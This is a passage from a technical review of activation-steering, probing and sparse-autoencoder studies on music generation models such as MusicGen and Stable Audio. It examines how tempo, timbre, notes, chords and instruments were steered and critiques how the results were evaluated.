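The beat tracker could still have exaggerated the changes, since such programs sometimes report half or double the tempo that a listener would tap. To explain the whole result, the tracker would have to halve the tempo of about 72% of the slow clips or double that of about 31% of the fast ones. Halving that many seems implausible, but doubling is less so for energetic music with busy drums. The paper reports a spread of ±8.5 beats per minute for the slow clips and ±17.4 for the fast ones. It doesn't define these figures,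 but if they are standard deviations, tracker errors can't be the main explanation, because halving would produce a spread of about 30 in the slow clips and doubling would produce about 62 in the fast ones.

Audio quality is harder to judge because the paper doesn't name the reference collection for FAD, and its results table has no FAD for unsteered music. The values are so useful mainly for comparing the four conditions. Within each attribute, the direction that changed the music more also has the higher FAD. Some of that difference may come from the intended change itself, because a collection of slow pieces will differ statistically from one with ordinary tempos even if every clip sounds clean.

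Facchiano and colleagues varied the steering strength $\lambda$ from 0 to 5. Up to about 1.5, tempo and brightness changed smoothly while FAD stayed relatively low. Beyond that, FAD rose sharply, the audio could contain artifacts, and stronger steering no longer reliably increased the attribute. The chosen strength of 1.25 is near the upper end of the usable range.

Within that range, a user can adjust the tempo continuously but can't set an exact value, because the strength that takes one prompt from 120 to 140 beats per minute may have a different effect on another. Zhao and colleagues later described the approach as limited to binary controls, in contrast to control over musical structure that changes over time. Training a model for the purpose allows more control. Lan and colleagues retrained a quarter of MusicGen-Melody to follow a tempo and chord progression supplied by the user. On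 a set of 100 pop songs, the beats in the output matched the requested ones with an F-score of 79%, allowing an error of 70 milliseconds. But the retraining used 5,000 songs and took about two days on four graphics cards, while a steering vector requires a few dozen prompts.

It is also unclear how much of the original piece steering preserves. Facchiano and colleagues argue that changing a prompt merely draws another sample from the model, whereas steering makes a finer adjustment. But they did not measure how similar the steered and unsteered clips were in melody or arrangement, or compare steering with simply adding "fast" to the prompt. Because MusicGen samples its tokens at random, even a small steering change could soon lead to a different melody. The results show that steering makes MusicGen's output faster on average, but not that it can speed up a piece while keeping it the same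 piece.

### A good direction is not a location

Facchiano and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that a block of middle layers is most responsible for encoding and controlling tempo and brightness. Others have repeated the conclusion, including Prokopiou and colleagues, who cite the paper as identifying middle layers as the most effective place to intervene.

The final tests added the tempo vector from layer 16 to all 48 layers. They show that layer 16 supplies a good direction, but not which of the 48 additions made the music faster. The layer scan doesn't show this either, because the paper doesn't make clear whether each vector was added only to its own layer or to every layer. If each vector was added to every layer, the scan compared only directions. If it was added only to its own layer, the direction and the location changed together, and either could explain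 a difference between layers.

To test whether layer 16 is the important place to intervene or simply supplies the best vector, researchers could add its vector at one layer at a time, then repeat the test with vectors from other layers. In the first case, almost any good tempo vector should work best at layer 16. In the second, the layer-16 vector should work well at several layers.

The vectors' lengths could also affect which layers look best. The scan did not rescale the vectors, and activations in a residual stream often grow with depth. A vector three times as long has three times the effect at the same strength, at least until it disrupts the model. Late layers might have done worse because their vectors were too long rather than because they pointed in the wrong direction.

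A vector from a late layer such as 45 could also work badly because it is taken from the end-of-sequence token, even if that layer represented tempo very well at the music positions. MusicGen-Melody doesn't predict anything at the prompt positions, so no later computation uses that token's output from the last layer. Training therefore does little to keep tempo information in a useful form at that token in the late layers.

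Facchiano and colleagues also compared the directions of the vectors from different layers. The layers fell into three blocks with similar directions within each, and the middle block spanned layers 10 to 18. The researchers interpret this as a sign that several layers act together to represent musical attributes, but neighbouring layers in a residual stream are expected to have similar directions. The boundaries between blocks are more informative, because they suggest that the representation of the prompt changes substantially around layers 10 and 18.

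Those layers are about 21% to 38% of the way through a 48-layer model, so they come before the middle. Facchiano and colleagues note that this agrees with the SynTheory probes, whose accuracy begins to rise at about 20% of the depth. They also cite Koo and colleagues' finding that emotion becomes readable at about the same point, earlier than key or genre. The agreement is therefore as good for the music's energy as for its tempo.

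### What else "fast" and "dark" contain

The overlap with emotion matters because the prompts mix tempo with energy. Only one of the four tempo prompts printed in the paper, for an "up-tempo R&B track", refers directly to speed. The others use words such as calm, restful, lively and uplifting.

More prompts do not solve this problem. Suppose that 80 of the 100 fast prompts and 10 of the slow ones describe energetic music. If energy has a direction $e$ in the activations, the vector contains

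$$0.8e - 0.1e = 0.7e$$

in addition to any direction for tempo. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, it would still contain $0.7e$. Averaging removes random differences between the two sets, while a consistent difference stays in the vector whether or not the researcher intended it.

The vector is still useful for control because the measured tempo did change, and a listener who asks for faster music may even prefer it to be livelier too. But the mixture undermines the conclusion that the vector represents tempo. MusicGen may have learned that energetic music is usually fast, in which case a pure energy vector would also raise the tempo. The patching study by Staniszewski and colleagues has the same weakness, so neither study can be used to confirm the other on this point.

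A researcher could easily build a better contrast by including equal numbers of energetic and calm prompts in both the fast and slow sets, for instance by asking for a fast but gentle waltz and a slow but aggressive metal song. Measuring loudness and perceived energy as well as tempo would show whether the new vector changes tempo alone. Facchiano and colleagues did not run this test, and they leave combinations such as "fast but dark" to future work.

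For timbre, the prompts mix the brightness of the sound with mood. "Somber" describes a feeling, and "deep and subdued", from another dark prompt, suggests low notes and quiet playing. The spectral centroid can't separate these possibilities, because it averages over everything in the clip. Take a clip with three quarters of its energy at 500 Hz, from a bass and a piano, and a quarter at 5,700 Hz, from cymbals. Its centroid is

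$$0.75 \times 500 + 0.25 \times 5{,}700 = 1{,}800 \text{ Hz}.$$

Halving the energy of the cymbals lowers the centroid to about 1,243 Hz, although no instrument's timbre has become darker. Playing the piano an octave lower would also lower the centroid. Hiss would raise it, making the clip measure as brighter.

Facchiano and colleagues also show spectrograms, which plot a clip's energy over frequency and time. The dark vector weakens the high frequencies and the bright vector strengthens them. This supports the centroid measurements, but it doesn't show whether the same instruments sound darker or the clip contains different ones.

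The paper does not report a listening test, which could have shown whether the steered music sounded faster or more energetic and whether its quality suffered. The beat tracker is a reasonable substitute for measuring tempo. For timbre, the evidence supports a claim about the balance of high and low frequencies, but it is too early to claim much more.

### Earlier steering of MusicGen

Facchiano and colleagues describe their work as the first study of direction vectors in large audio models, and as the first they know of to steer such a model using its internal representations. Two studies published a year earlier, in 2024, contradict this. In one, *SMITIN*, Koo and colleagues steered MusicGen's attention heads along directions taken from probes, with adjustable strength, and ran a listening test. Facchiano and colleagues cite only an earlier workshop paper by Koo and colleagues, which proposes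 such steering but does not carry it out.

The other study is closer in method. In November 2024, Vélez Vásquez and colleagues tried two interventions on MusicGen, using 100 prompts for each instrument or genre. Their "replace" technique was patching with an average, in which the mean activation for piano prompts, for example, replaced the activation in a guitar run. Their "adjust" technique subtracted the guitar mean from the activation and added the piano mean:

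$$h - \mu_{\text{guitar}} + \mu_{\text{piano}} = h + (\mu_{\text{piano}} - \mu_{\text{guitar}})$$

This is difference-of-means steering at a strength of 1. Each intervention changed the output of a single component (the self-attention, cross-attention or MLP of one layer), and MusicGen-small has 72 of these components.

Their prompts were also better controlled, because all of them followed one fixed template and two prompts could differ in only one attribute. Using this template for tempo would have avoided much of the confusion with energy, but they left tempo for later work.

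The results were less encouraging than those for tempo and brightness. As measured by an audio classifier, the interventions reduced the original instrument or genre much more reliably than they introduced the desired one. Interventions on the MLPs worked much better than those on attention, and instruments were easier to change than genres. All the interventions altered the rest of the music more than Vélez Vásquez and colleagues wanted.

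Part of the difference may be that every piece already has a tempo and some balance of high and low frequencies, so steering only has to change them, whereas adding a piano requires the model to produce something that was absent. The number of interventions probably matters too, since one-to-all steering modifies all 48 layers, while the 2024 experiments changed one component of one layer.

The studies also differ on which layers work best. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues got their best results at the final layer in all three sizes of MusicGen, and their worst at the first. They suggest that later layers can compensate for an early change. Facchiano and colleagues got their best vectors from roughly the second quarter of the network. These results are compatible if the 2024 experiments measured at which layer a single change survives to the output and the later ones measured which layer provides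 the most useful direction. One-to-all steering avoids compensation by repeating the change at every layer, which may explain much of its success but also means that it provides little evidence of where musical attributes are represented.

Others had already steered a large music model with a difference of means. Facchiano and colleagues' contribution was to show that a vector computed from ordinary text prompts, without labelled audio, can shift MusicGen's measured tempo and spectral balance in both directions and by adjustable amounts.

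## Steering with directions learned from labelled audio

The tempo and timbre vectors came from text prompts, so that method works only for attributes a prompt can evoke. MusicGen responds to "fast", but it hardly responds to a request for a particular chord quality or interval. For such attributes, a researcher can instead use labelled recordings to train a probe that tells clips with the attribute from clips without it, then steer the model along the direction the probe relies on.

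### Adding instruments through attention heads

In *SMITIN* (2024), Koo and colleagues steered MusicGen-large toward drums, bass, guitar or piano. They adapted inference-time intervention (ITI), a method that other researchers had used to make language models more truthful. A linear probe on each attention head, trained on mixes with and without the instrument, supplies a direction $\theta$, and steering changes the head's output $z$ to

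$$z + \alpha\, w\, \sigma\, \theta.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $\sigma$ is how much the head's output normally varies along $\theta$, and $w$ is the head's weight. Weights range from 0 for the head with the least accurate probe to 1 for the head with the most accurate. The scale is cubed, so a head whose probe accuracy is halfway between the two gets 0.125.

The original ITI method pushes the best heads equally at every step, which often caused abrupt changes in the music. SMITIN intervenes only at every fifth step, or ten times a second, and uses the probes to adjust the strength. It takes the median probability from the 16 most accurate probes and compares it with a threshold based on their accuracy in training. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, the weights shrink by 10% if the median has risen from 0.50 to 0.60 since the last intervention, and grow by 5% if it has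 fallen from 0.60 to 0.55. Steering stops once the median reaches 0.80 and restarts at the initial weights if the median drops back below 0.80.

To test this, Koo and colleagues gave MusicGen three-second excerpts that lacked the target instrument and had it continue them. The table shows averages over the four instruments. The success rate is the share of time steps at which the median probe output exceeds the threshold, and similarity measures how closely the continuation matches the excerpt.

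| Method | Success rate | FAD | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 7.4% | 0.319 | 0.916 |
| Prompt to add the instrument | 12.8% | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| Original ITI | 49.9% | 0.420 | 0.896 |
| SMITIN | 23.3% | 0.336 | 0.913 |

SMITIN outperforms prompting on all three measures. ITI has twice SMITIN's success rate but a clearly worse FAD. Some of ITI's lead may come from the stopping rule, since SMITIN stops intervening once the probes cross the threshold, while ITI continues. When the music started from a text description instead of an excerpt, SMITIN at its normal strength succeeded no more often than adding the instrument to the prompt (29.7% against 30.8%). Doubling the strength raised SMITIN's success rate to 39.5%.

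Adding several instruments was much harder. When an excerpt had one instrument and the goal was to add the other three, all three appeared in 1.2% of SMITIN's continuations and 0.4% of the prompted ones.

Probes trained on ten pairs of examples, about a minute of music, were less accurate than probes trained on the full set, but steering with them had a higher success rate (31.0% compared with 23.3%). Koo and colleagues suggest that less confident probes trigger more intervention. A high success rate is therefore not evidence that a direction is good.

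### Mixing genres with probe weights

In *Fine-Grained control over Music Generation with Activation Steering*, Panda, Joe and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to steer genre. They trained the probes to distinguish genres, such as rock and pop, from MusicGen-Melody's activations for ten-second clips from public genre collections, then used each probe's weights as a steering vector.

A linear probe's weight vector can differ a lot from the difference of means. Suppose rock and pop activations differ on average by (2, 2), and within each genre the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. If the two numbers vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by that number's variance within a genre, so its weights are proportional to (2, 0.22). Giving the noisier number less weight improves classification, but steering along (2, 0.22) moves the first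 number from its typical rock value to its typical pop value while leaving the second almost unchanged.

Panda and colleagues found that probes trained to minimise squared error steered better than probes trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Their formula for the steered activation is

$$h \leftarrow \frac{h + \alpha r}{1+\alpha},$$

where $r$ is the probe direction scaled to length 1. They divide by $1+\alpha$ to keep the activation's length constant, but that works only if $r$ is about as long as $h$. With a length of 50 and $\alpha = 4$, the formula as printed would shrink the activation to a length of about 10. MusicGen's own rescaling before each layer limits the damage, but the updates from later layers would then count for more than usual.

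Panda and colleagues used CLAP to score each steered track on two labels, its original genre and the target genre. Steering a rock track toward pop raised its pop score from 0.012 to 0.202, and steering a hip-hop track toward folk raised its folk score from 0.006 to 0.250. The original genre still scored much higher in both cases, and they describe the results as fusion. This is a weak test of fusion because, with only two labels, anything that makes a track sound less like rock raises its pop score, even if no listener would hear pop in it.

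### Directions from a probe's gradients

Zhao and colleagues call their method MusicRFM, after the recursive feature machines (RFMs) that supply its directions. For each target, such as the note C♯, they trained an RFM at each of MusicGen-large's 48 layers on labelled synthetic clips. An RFM is nonlinear, so it has no single weight vector to steer along. It does have a gradient $g_i$ for each clip, which is the direction in which that clip's activation would have to move to raise the predictor's score fastest. The method combines the gradients of all $n$ clips into a matrix,

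$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top},$$

and steers along its top eigenvector $q$, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive on average. If two clips have the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1), then $M$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $q$ is (1, 0). The steering direction keeps what the two gradients share. An eigenvector has no sign, so it also takes the labels to establish which way along $q$ leads to more C♯.

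During generation, layer $\ell$ at step $t$ receives

$$h'_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell} + \eta_0\, w_\ell\, \phi(t)\, \psi(t)\; q_\ell .$$

The overall strength is $\eta_0$. The schedule $\phi(t)$ changes the strength over time, and $\psi(t)$ is a random switch that is on at 30% of the steps in the main experiments. The layer weight $w_\ell$ depends on how well the probe at that layer predicts the attribute. Zhao and colleagues rescale the probe scores so that the worst layer has 0 and the best has 1, then raise them to the power $1/0.95$. The resulting weights are nearly proportional to the rescaled scores (a score of 0.50 gives a weight of 0.48), although they call the method exponential weighting.

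They introduced the weights and the switch because steering every layer equally at every step damaged the music. The probe then found the target in 96.4% of clips, but the CLAP similarity between the music and its prompt was 0.155, compared with 0.332 for unsteered music. When they steered at 30% of the steps, the probe found the target in 69.7% of clips and the similarity was 0.306. Steering only the eight layers with the best probes, at every step, gave slightly worse results (67.8% and 0.291).

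The comparison shows that fewer interventions do less damage. It does not show that the layers where a probe reads an attribute best are the right ones to steer, because it did not include eight randomly chosen layers. Choosing layers by probe performance can go badly wrong, as when AUSteer chose layer 22 of ACE-Step for piano.

### Notes respond, scales barely do

In the main test, Zhao and colleagues generated 250 clips for each target at each of four steering strengths. They also tried prompting alone, by adding a hint such as "Note: C#" to the text prompt, and prompting combined with steering. The table gives the share of clips in which a separate set of RFM probes, trained on the same synthetic clips, detected the target.

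| Attribute | Guessing | Prompt only | Steering, 0.15 | Steering, 0.60 | Prompt and steering, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.083 | 0.436 | 0.231 | 0.824 | 0.952 |
| Intervals | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Chord quality | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.271 | 0.344 | 0.347 |
| Time signatures | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.172 | 0.245 | 0.267 |
| Chord progressions | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.114 | 0.129 |
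| Scales | 0.143 | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.176 | 0.230 |

Steering controlled only notes reliably. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy for notes rose from 0.23 to 0.82, but the 0.23 was measured with the weakest steering rather than with none, so the total effect is probably larger. CLAP similarity to the prompt fell from 0.332 without steering to 0.303 at the highest strength. For time signatures, similarity fell further, to 0.264, and accuracy reached only 0.245.

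An analysis of the audio without probes supports the result for notes. Zhao and colleagues counted a clip as correct if the target was the strongest of the twelve pitch classes. The share of correct clips rose from 18.5% at the weakest steering strength to 66.5% at the strongest. Prompting alone reached 36.0%, and prompting and steering together reached 85.1%. The test measures only which pitch dominates a clip, so if the target were C♯, a drone on that note would pass as easily as a melody.

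An ordinary chord-recognition program found the target chord quality in 24.4% of clips at the weakest steering strength and 35.0% at the strongest, close to the probe's figures. For scales, the prompt alone did better than steering alone at every strength. Zhao and colleagues told reviewers that steering above a strength of 0.30 beats prompting in every category, but their own table contradicts this for scales.

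They measured tempo by the rate of note onsets, weighted by onset strength. Steering toward "slow" reduced this rate to 18.7, well below the 25.0 achieved with a prompt, while steering toward "fast" raised it to 31.7, only slightly above the prompt's 30.6. They accept in the same reply that the tempo probe had essentially learned how often events occur, so the direction may make the music busier without changing its beat.

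Zhao and colleagues also steered with directions from RFMs they had trained on keys in real recordings. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.148 with the weakest steering to 0.619 with the strongest, but CLAP similarity fell from 0.315 to 0.247.

### Two attributes at once, and changes over time

Steering adds vectors, so a researcher can combine one for a note with another for a chord quality. Zhao and colleagues tried every pairing of notes, chord qualities and intervals, with each vector at a strength of 0.30 or 0.60. At 0.60, the probes detected the target note in 92.0% of clips, the chord quality in 39.0% and the interval in 30.0%.

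These figures are higher than for one attribute at a time, but CLAP similarity to the prompt fell to between 0.13 and 0.17, about as low as with unrestricted steering of every layer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the music became less varied as it drifted from the prompts, and that this made the attributes easier for probes to detect. They scored each attribute separately, so the results don't show how often both targets appeared together.

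Steering with two vectors at 0.30 each moved the music much further from unsteered MusicGen than a single note vector at 0.60 did, even though the two vectors' combined strength is at most 0.60. The Fréchet distance was about 0.57, compared with 0.18 for the single vector. Either the vectors interact badly, or this experiment did not skip steps at random as the single-attribute one did. The paper doesn't specify whether it skipped steps.

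The schedule $\phi(t)$ can also fade an attribute in or out. A linear fade-out multiplies the steering strength by $1 - t/1500$, so the strength reaches zero after 30 seconds. Other schedules include an exponential fade-out that halves the strength about every seven seconds and a sine wave that raises and lowers it. A linear fade-in applies the same total strength as the linear fade-out, but its CLAP similarity was lower (0.227 against 0.257).

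For a *crossfade*, the researchers lowered the strength for one note from 0.45 to 0 while raising it for another from 0 to 0.45. Across 500 random pairs of notes, the probe's average score for the first note fell during the 30 seconds and its average score for the second rose. They describe prompt adherence as stable, though CLAP similarity was 0.250, about a quarter lower than without steering.

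The crossfade plots show scores from the probe at layer 37, one of the layers that can receive the steering vectors. If the researchers recorded these scores during generation, the probe would detect the added vectors, and the curves would partly follow the schedule even if the audio did not change. Tracking the two pitches in the finished audio would avoid this problem.

### Why readable attributes can resist steering

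The accuracy of MusicRFM's probes on an attribute poorly predicts how well that attribute can be steered. The strongest steering achieved 81% of the possible gain from chance to perfect accuracy for notes, which the probes identify least accurately. It achieved 15% for intervals, 13% for chord quality and 4% for scales, all of which the probes identify with more than 95% accuracy.

Scales are hard to steer partly because they have no single direction to push along, as the linear probe's failure on them suggested. The notes that make music more Dorian depend on the starting note. In an idealised case with twelve starting notes, each needing a change at right angles to the others, the gradients would point in twelve directions and each eigenvector would capture a twelfth of the predictor's sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues computed between 8 and 24 components for their more complex attributes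 but steered along only the first. Steering worked better for keys, which fits this explanation because a particular key, such as D major, corresponds to a fixed set of notes.

A constant steering vector is also poorly suited to patterns in time. Apart from the random skipping, MusicRFM adds the same vector throughout a clip, whereas a chord progression requires different chords at different times. Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to their probes' averaging over time, but that can't be the whole explanation, because those probes identify scales and progressions very accurately.

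Neither explanation fits chord quality as well. It doesn't depend on order, and even a linear probe classifies it with 83% accuracy, so it has usable directions. The target quality may conflict with the rest of the music. Most songs mix major and minor chords, and few consist mainly of augmented ones, so reaching the target requires the model to depart from much of what it learned.

Another possibility is that the model doesn't rely on the features the probe detects. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features that cause a probe's score in two small language models and found that these features barely overlap with those that drive the text the models generate. Nobody has done this in a music model.

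In an extreme case from a speech model, LAION's *What is written in the activations* (2026) reports that probes recovered voice quality almost fully from the activations, but steering along the probes' directions destroyed the speech at every strength tested. For language models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark that scores methods separately on reading and steering. On this benchmark, prompting steered better than any method that changes activations. MusicRFM's advantage over prompting in controlling notes may therefore depend on how poorly MusicGen follows instructions such as "Note: C#".

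If the right direction depends on the music, it can be recomputed as the music develops. *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026) does this for Stable Audio Open by training a small probe to read pitches from the compressed audio, then following the probe's gradient during generation toward pitches the user chooses. The method significantly improved melodic coherence and accepts any pitch-class targets. Because it acts on the clip being denoised rather than on activations inside the transformer, it provides little evidence about where the transformer represents melody.

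### Early layers or layers 12 to 14 in Stable Audio Open

*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* steers this model with a simpler method, adding the weights of linear probes for instruments, vocals and genres to the transformer's activations. The probes' scores rise steadily with steering strength. Each direction mostly affects its own attribute, and the directions work with many prompts.

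Probe steering is strongest at early layers, whereas the patching experiment by Staniszewski and colleagues found that most of the prompt's control came through layers 12 to 14. The two methods intervene differently, since patching changed what one layer receives from the text and probe steering adds a vector directly to the activations. Both results can be true if the model takes in the text mainly at layers 12 to 14 but vectors added at early layers can also change the music.

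This is plausible because, at each denoising step, the early layers receive the partly denoised clip before most of the prompt's information has arrived. A "violin" direction at layer 3 probably represents evidence that the clip already contains a violin. Adding it would make the later layers process the clip as violin music. The words of the prompt would matter less, which fits the finding that the directions work with many prompts.

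Steering an early layer might also work by changing the queries in layers 12 to 14, which determine which words those layers attend to. That could strengthen a piano the prompt mentions, but it couldn't add a violin the prompt doesn't mention. To separate the two routes, a researcher could steer an early layer while holding the cross-attention outputs of layers 12 to 14 at their unsteered values. If the violin still appeared, the effect would not depend on those layers' cross-attention to the text.

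The best layer also depends on how success is measured. The probe study measures the size of the effect, while Staniszewski and colleagues score how much of an attribute steering adds relative to how much it changes the rest of the clip. A change made at an early layer passes through more layers, so it could produce both the largest effect and the most side effects. Vector length may also matter, as in the scan of MusicGen's layers. If activations grow with depth, a vector of fixed length is a larger relative change at an early layer.

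In *Mood Vectors in Audio Diffusion*, Camporese chose which layers of the newer Stable Audio 3 to steer by how well mood could be read from them. Mood was most separable at layer 11, with 88.3% accuracy. Steering the five layers where mood was most separable moved clips from grief toward euphoria, and steering strength had an average rank correlation of 0.713 with CLAP scores. Layers chosen this way can therefore work for steering, but other layers might work better.

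### Judging steering with the probe that produced it

All this work raises the question of how far a probe can judge steering along its own direction. A linear probe scores an activation $h$ as $\theta \cdot h$. If $\theta$ has length 1, steering changes the score to

$$\theta \cdot (h + \eta\theta) = \theta \cdot h + \eta,$$

so it rises by exactly the steering strength, whether or not the music changes. Running the finished audio through an unsteered model removes this automatic increase. Even then, steering may have produced sounds that trigger the probe without containing what a listener would call the attribute.

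Koo and colleagues acknowledged that their success rate might have this problem and compared it with four outside instrument recognisers, finding average correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. Listeners on a crowdsourcing site also judged 1,280 clips. Their judgements correlated with the success rate at 0.58 on average, about as well as they did with most of the outside recognisers. The correlation was much higher for drums (0.78) than for piano (0.45). Among clips with below-median success rates, listeners' average score for hearing the instrument was more than twice the probes' score, so the probes missed some instruments that people heard.

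The same listeners rated overall quality from 1 to 5. For music generated from text, SMITIN averaged 3.80, compared with 3.67 for no intervention and 3.55 for the original ITI. For continuations, all the methods scored within 0.1 points of each other. These ratings are good evidence that SMITIN doesn't harm quality.

The objection came up for MusicRFM in peer review for ICLR 2026, where the three reviewers initially scored the paper 2, 6 and 8. One asked why the paper had not used an ordinary chord estimator to evaluate the chords. Another said the critical issue was the lack of a comparison with simple prompting. In response, Zhao and colleagues added the prompt baseline and measured pitch, chords and onsets from the audio, and the conference accepted the paper.

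The added measurements suggest that the probes slightly overstate how well steering works. At a strength of 0.30, the probe detected the target note in more steered clips than prompted ones (46.1% against 43.6%), but the pitch analysis found the note dominant in slightly fewer (34.5% against 36.0%). At higher strengths, steering does much better than prompting on both measures, so the main result for notes still holds.

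Zhao and colleagues argue that the agreement between probes and outside measurements extends to categories that have no good outside measurement. This is reasonable for trends. But for chords, both measures show weak control, so extending the agreement to scales gives no reason to think that the probes have missed strong control there. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the low scores partly to the gap between bare synthetic clips and full arrangements. That could be true, but it would make the probe a less reliable measure of success as well as failure.

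One reviewer heard almost the opposite of what the tables show. In the demonstration clips, control seemed fairly good and the music seemed damaged, whereas the tables suggest weak control and acceptable quality. The paper's listening test cannot resolve this. Twelve people rated 24 clips, with two examples each for notes, chords, intervals and tempo, and they judged quality and adherence to the target together. The average ratings were:

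| Version | Chords | Intervals | Notes | Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.7 | 54.8 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| Steering without layer weights or skipped steps | 69.2 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 73.3 |
| MusicRFM | 73.5 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.4 |

Steering raised the ratings for every attribute, including chords and intervals, which it barely controls according to the probes. But there were only two examples of each, so the chord result may depend on which targets were used. The listeners came from a university computer science forum and averaged 9.6 years of musical experience, so they may have noticed changes that other people would miss. They did not hear any clips made by prompting alone.

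The Stable Audio Open study used an independent audio-language model to evaluate steering. The results confirmed that steering can suppress an instrument, voice or genre, but the evidence that it can add one was more tentative. Moderate steering seemed to add the target in some settings, while strong steering could degrade the clip. The probes' scores did not show this limit, because they rose steadily as steering strength increased.

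## Finding and steering features without labels

Probes and contrasting prompts start from a category that researchers chose in advance, so they cannot reveal an attribute that nobody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) splits activations into recurring parts, called features, without using labels. Researchers then listen to the music that activates each feature to work out what it represents. SAEs were already common in language-model research when Singh and colleagues applied them to MusicGen.

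### How an SAE splits up an activation

An SAE is a small network that compresses each activation into a short list of active features and then rebuilds it. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad z = \text{TopK}(h), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d.$$

The encoder $W_e$ gives every feature a score, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The top-k step keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_d$ has one column per feature, each a direction in activation space. It rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active feature's column by its score and adding the results. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between the activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the largest SAEs that Singh and colleagues trained, $x$ has 2,048 numbers, there are 65,536 features, and at most 100 of them can be active at once.

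The choice of $k$ affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers and harpsichord music often produces (4, 3). With $k = 1$, the SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly only if it has a feature pointing along (0.8, 0.6), which it would use at strength 5. With $k = 2$, it could also reconstruct the activation exactly by combining a feature along (1, 0) at strength 4 with one along (0, 1) at strength 3, and neither feature would have to correspond to harpsichord music.

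### What survives in MusicGen

In a language model, researchers can interpret a feature by reading the words that activate it most. MusicGen's 20-millisecond tokens are too short to interpret by ear, so Singh and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over whole ten-second clips and listened to the ten clips with the highest averages. Averaging hides which moments activated the feature. If a feature responds to a certain cymbal crash, a listener may notice only that all ten clips are rock music.

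The clips came from MusicSet, a collection of about 160,000, most of them around ten seconds long. Singh and colleagues ran them through the small and large MusicGen models without text prompts and saved activations from five layers of each. They trained four SAEs per layer, with 4 or 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions and with $k$ set to 32 or 100. Of the roughly 1.1 million features in the resulting 40 SAEs, they kept the 4,697 that were active in 1% to 25% of the validation clips.

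A clip counted if the feature was active at even one time step, so the upper limit probably removes features for anything common, such as drums or a particular note. The published examples therefore don't show that MusicGen lacks a tempo feature, even though none appears among them.

The table shows how many features survived in MusicGen-large.

| SAE settings | Layer 2 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 | Layer 46 |
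|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as many features, $k$ = 32 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 32 times as many features, $k$ = 32 | 30 | 117 | 149 | 135 | 71 |
| 4 times as many features, $k$ = 100 | 407 | 109 | 147 | 28 | 25 |
| 32 times as many features, $k$ = 100 | 2,344 | 222 | 412 | 131 | 177 |

Half of the surviving features come from one SAE at layer 2. When the SAEs have the same number of features but $k = 32$, layer 2 has the fewest surviving features of the five layers instead of the most. The counts therefore can't show which layers contain the most musical concepts.

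Only 170 of the features came from MusicGen-small. Singh and colleagues suggest that larger models organise music in a way that makes interpretable features easier to extract. But changing $k$ alone altered the number of features at layer 2 nearly eightyfold, so the settings may have suited the larger model better.

The total also includes duplicates. Three different SAEs at layer 36 each found a feature for distorted rock, for example.

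### Features with and without names

Some features match familiar categories. Singh and colleagues labelled several by hand, including features for taiko and other low-pitched drums, hardstyle techno, rock guitar solos, and baroque harpsichord. The harpsichord feature also responds to string music in a similar style.

Other features respond to music that shares an audible quality with no established name. One is active for a single sustained note on any instrument, another for wavering bell-like sounds, and a third for assorted electronic beeps and glitches. A fourth responds to sentimental pop piano played from MIDI files, apparently because of its rigid timing and compressed dynamics, so at least some of these features reflect how music is produced rather than how it is composed.

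Singh and colleagues compare such features to the stock phrases of eighteenth-century galant music, which composers learned by practice and scholars described only later. They propose treating the features as hypotheses about musical structure. This seems right, because ten clips that strongly activate a feature don't establish what it responds to. To test the single-note feature, a researcher could play it new sustained notes, then add a second note and check whether the feature becomes inactive.

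### Labelling features automatically

Listening to ten clips for each of 655 features, 1% of the features in one large SAE, would take 18 hours, so Singh and colleagues automated the labelling. They gave the multimodal language model Gemini 1.5 Flash each feature's ten clips and asked it to name what the clips shared. They also used Essentia, a set of trained audio classifiers, to tag the clips by genre, mood and instrument. They then used CLAP to score how well each label matched the audio.

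In a comparison of labels from Essentia and Gemini, 80 people each listened to three clips for each of ten features, chose the best label from a list and rated their confidence in it. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia's labels and 3.19 for Gemini's. Essentia's labels also had higher CLAP scores. But its classifiers choose from fixed lists of tags, so they are least useful for unnamed features, which are the main reason to search without labels.

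The ratings are also hard to interpret without a control. Three randomly chosen clips may well have something in common, such as being "electronic" or "relaxing", and people rated only the label they had picked as the best. It is also uncertain how well CLAP measures label quality, since it scored the labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash higher than those from three newer Gemini models.

Labels can also be correct but too general. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. To isolate the sound each feature responds to, they joined the moments when it was active into two-second segments, then had a captioning model describe them. The caption for a feature that responds to the sound "ba" was "a man is speaking". A feature for one chord could similarly be labelled "piano".

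### Steering with one feature at a time

Each feature comes with a ready-made steering vector, its column in the decoder. Singh and colleagues added this column to the residual stream of MusicGen-large:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\beta\,W_{d,j}$$

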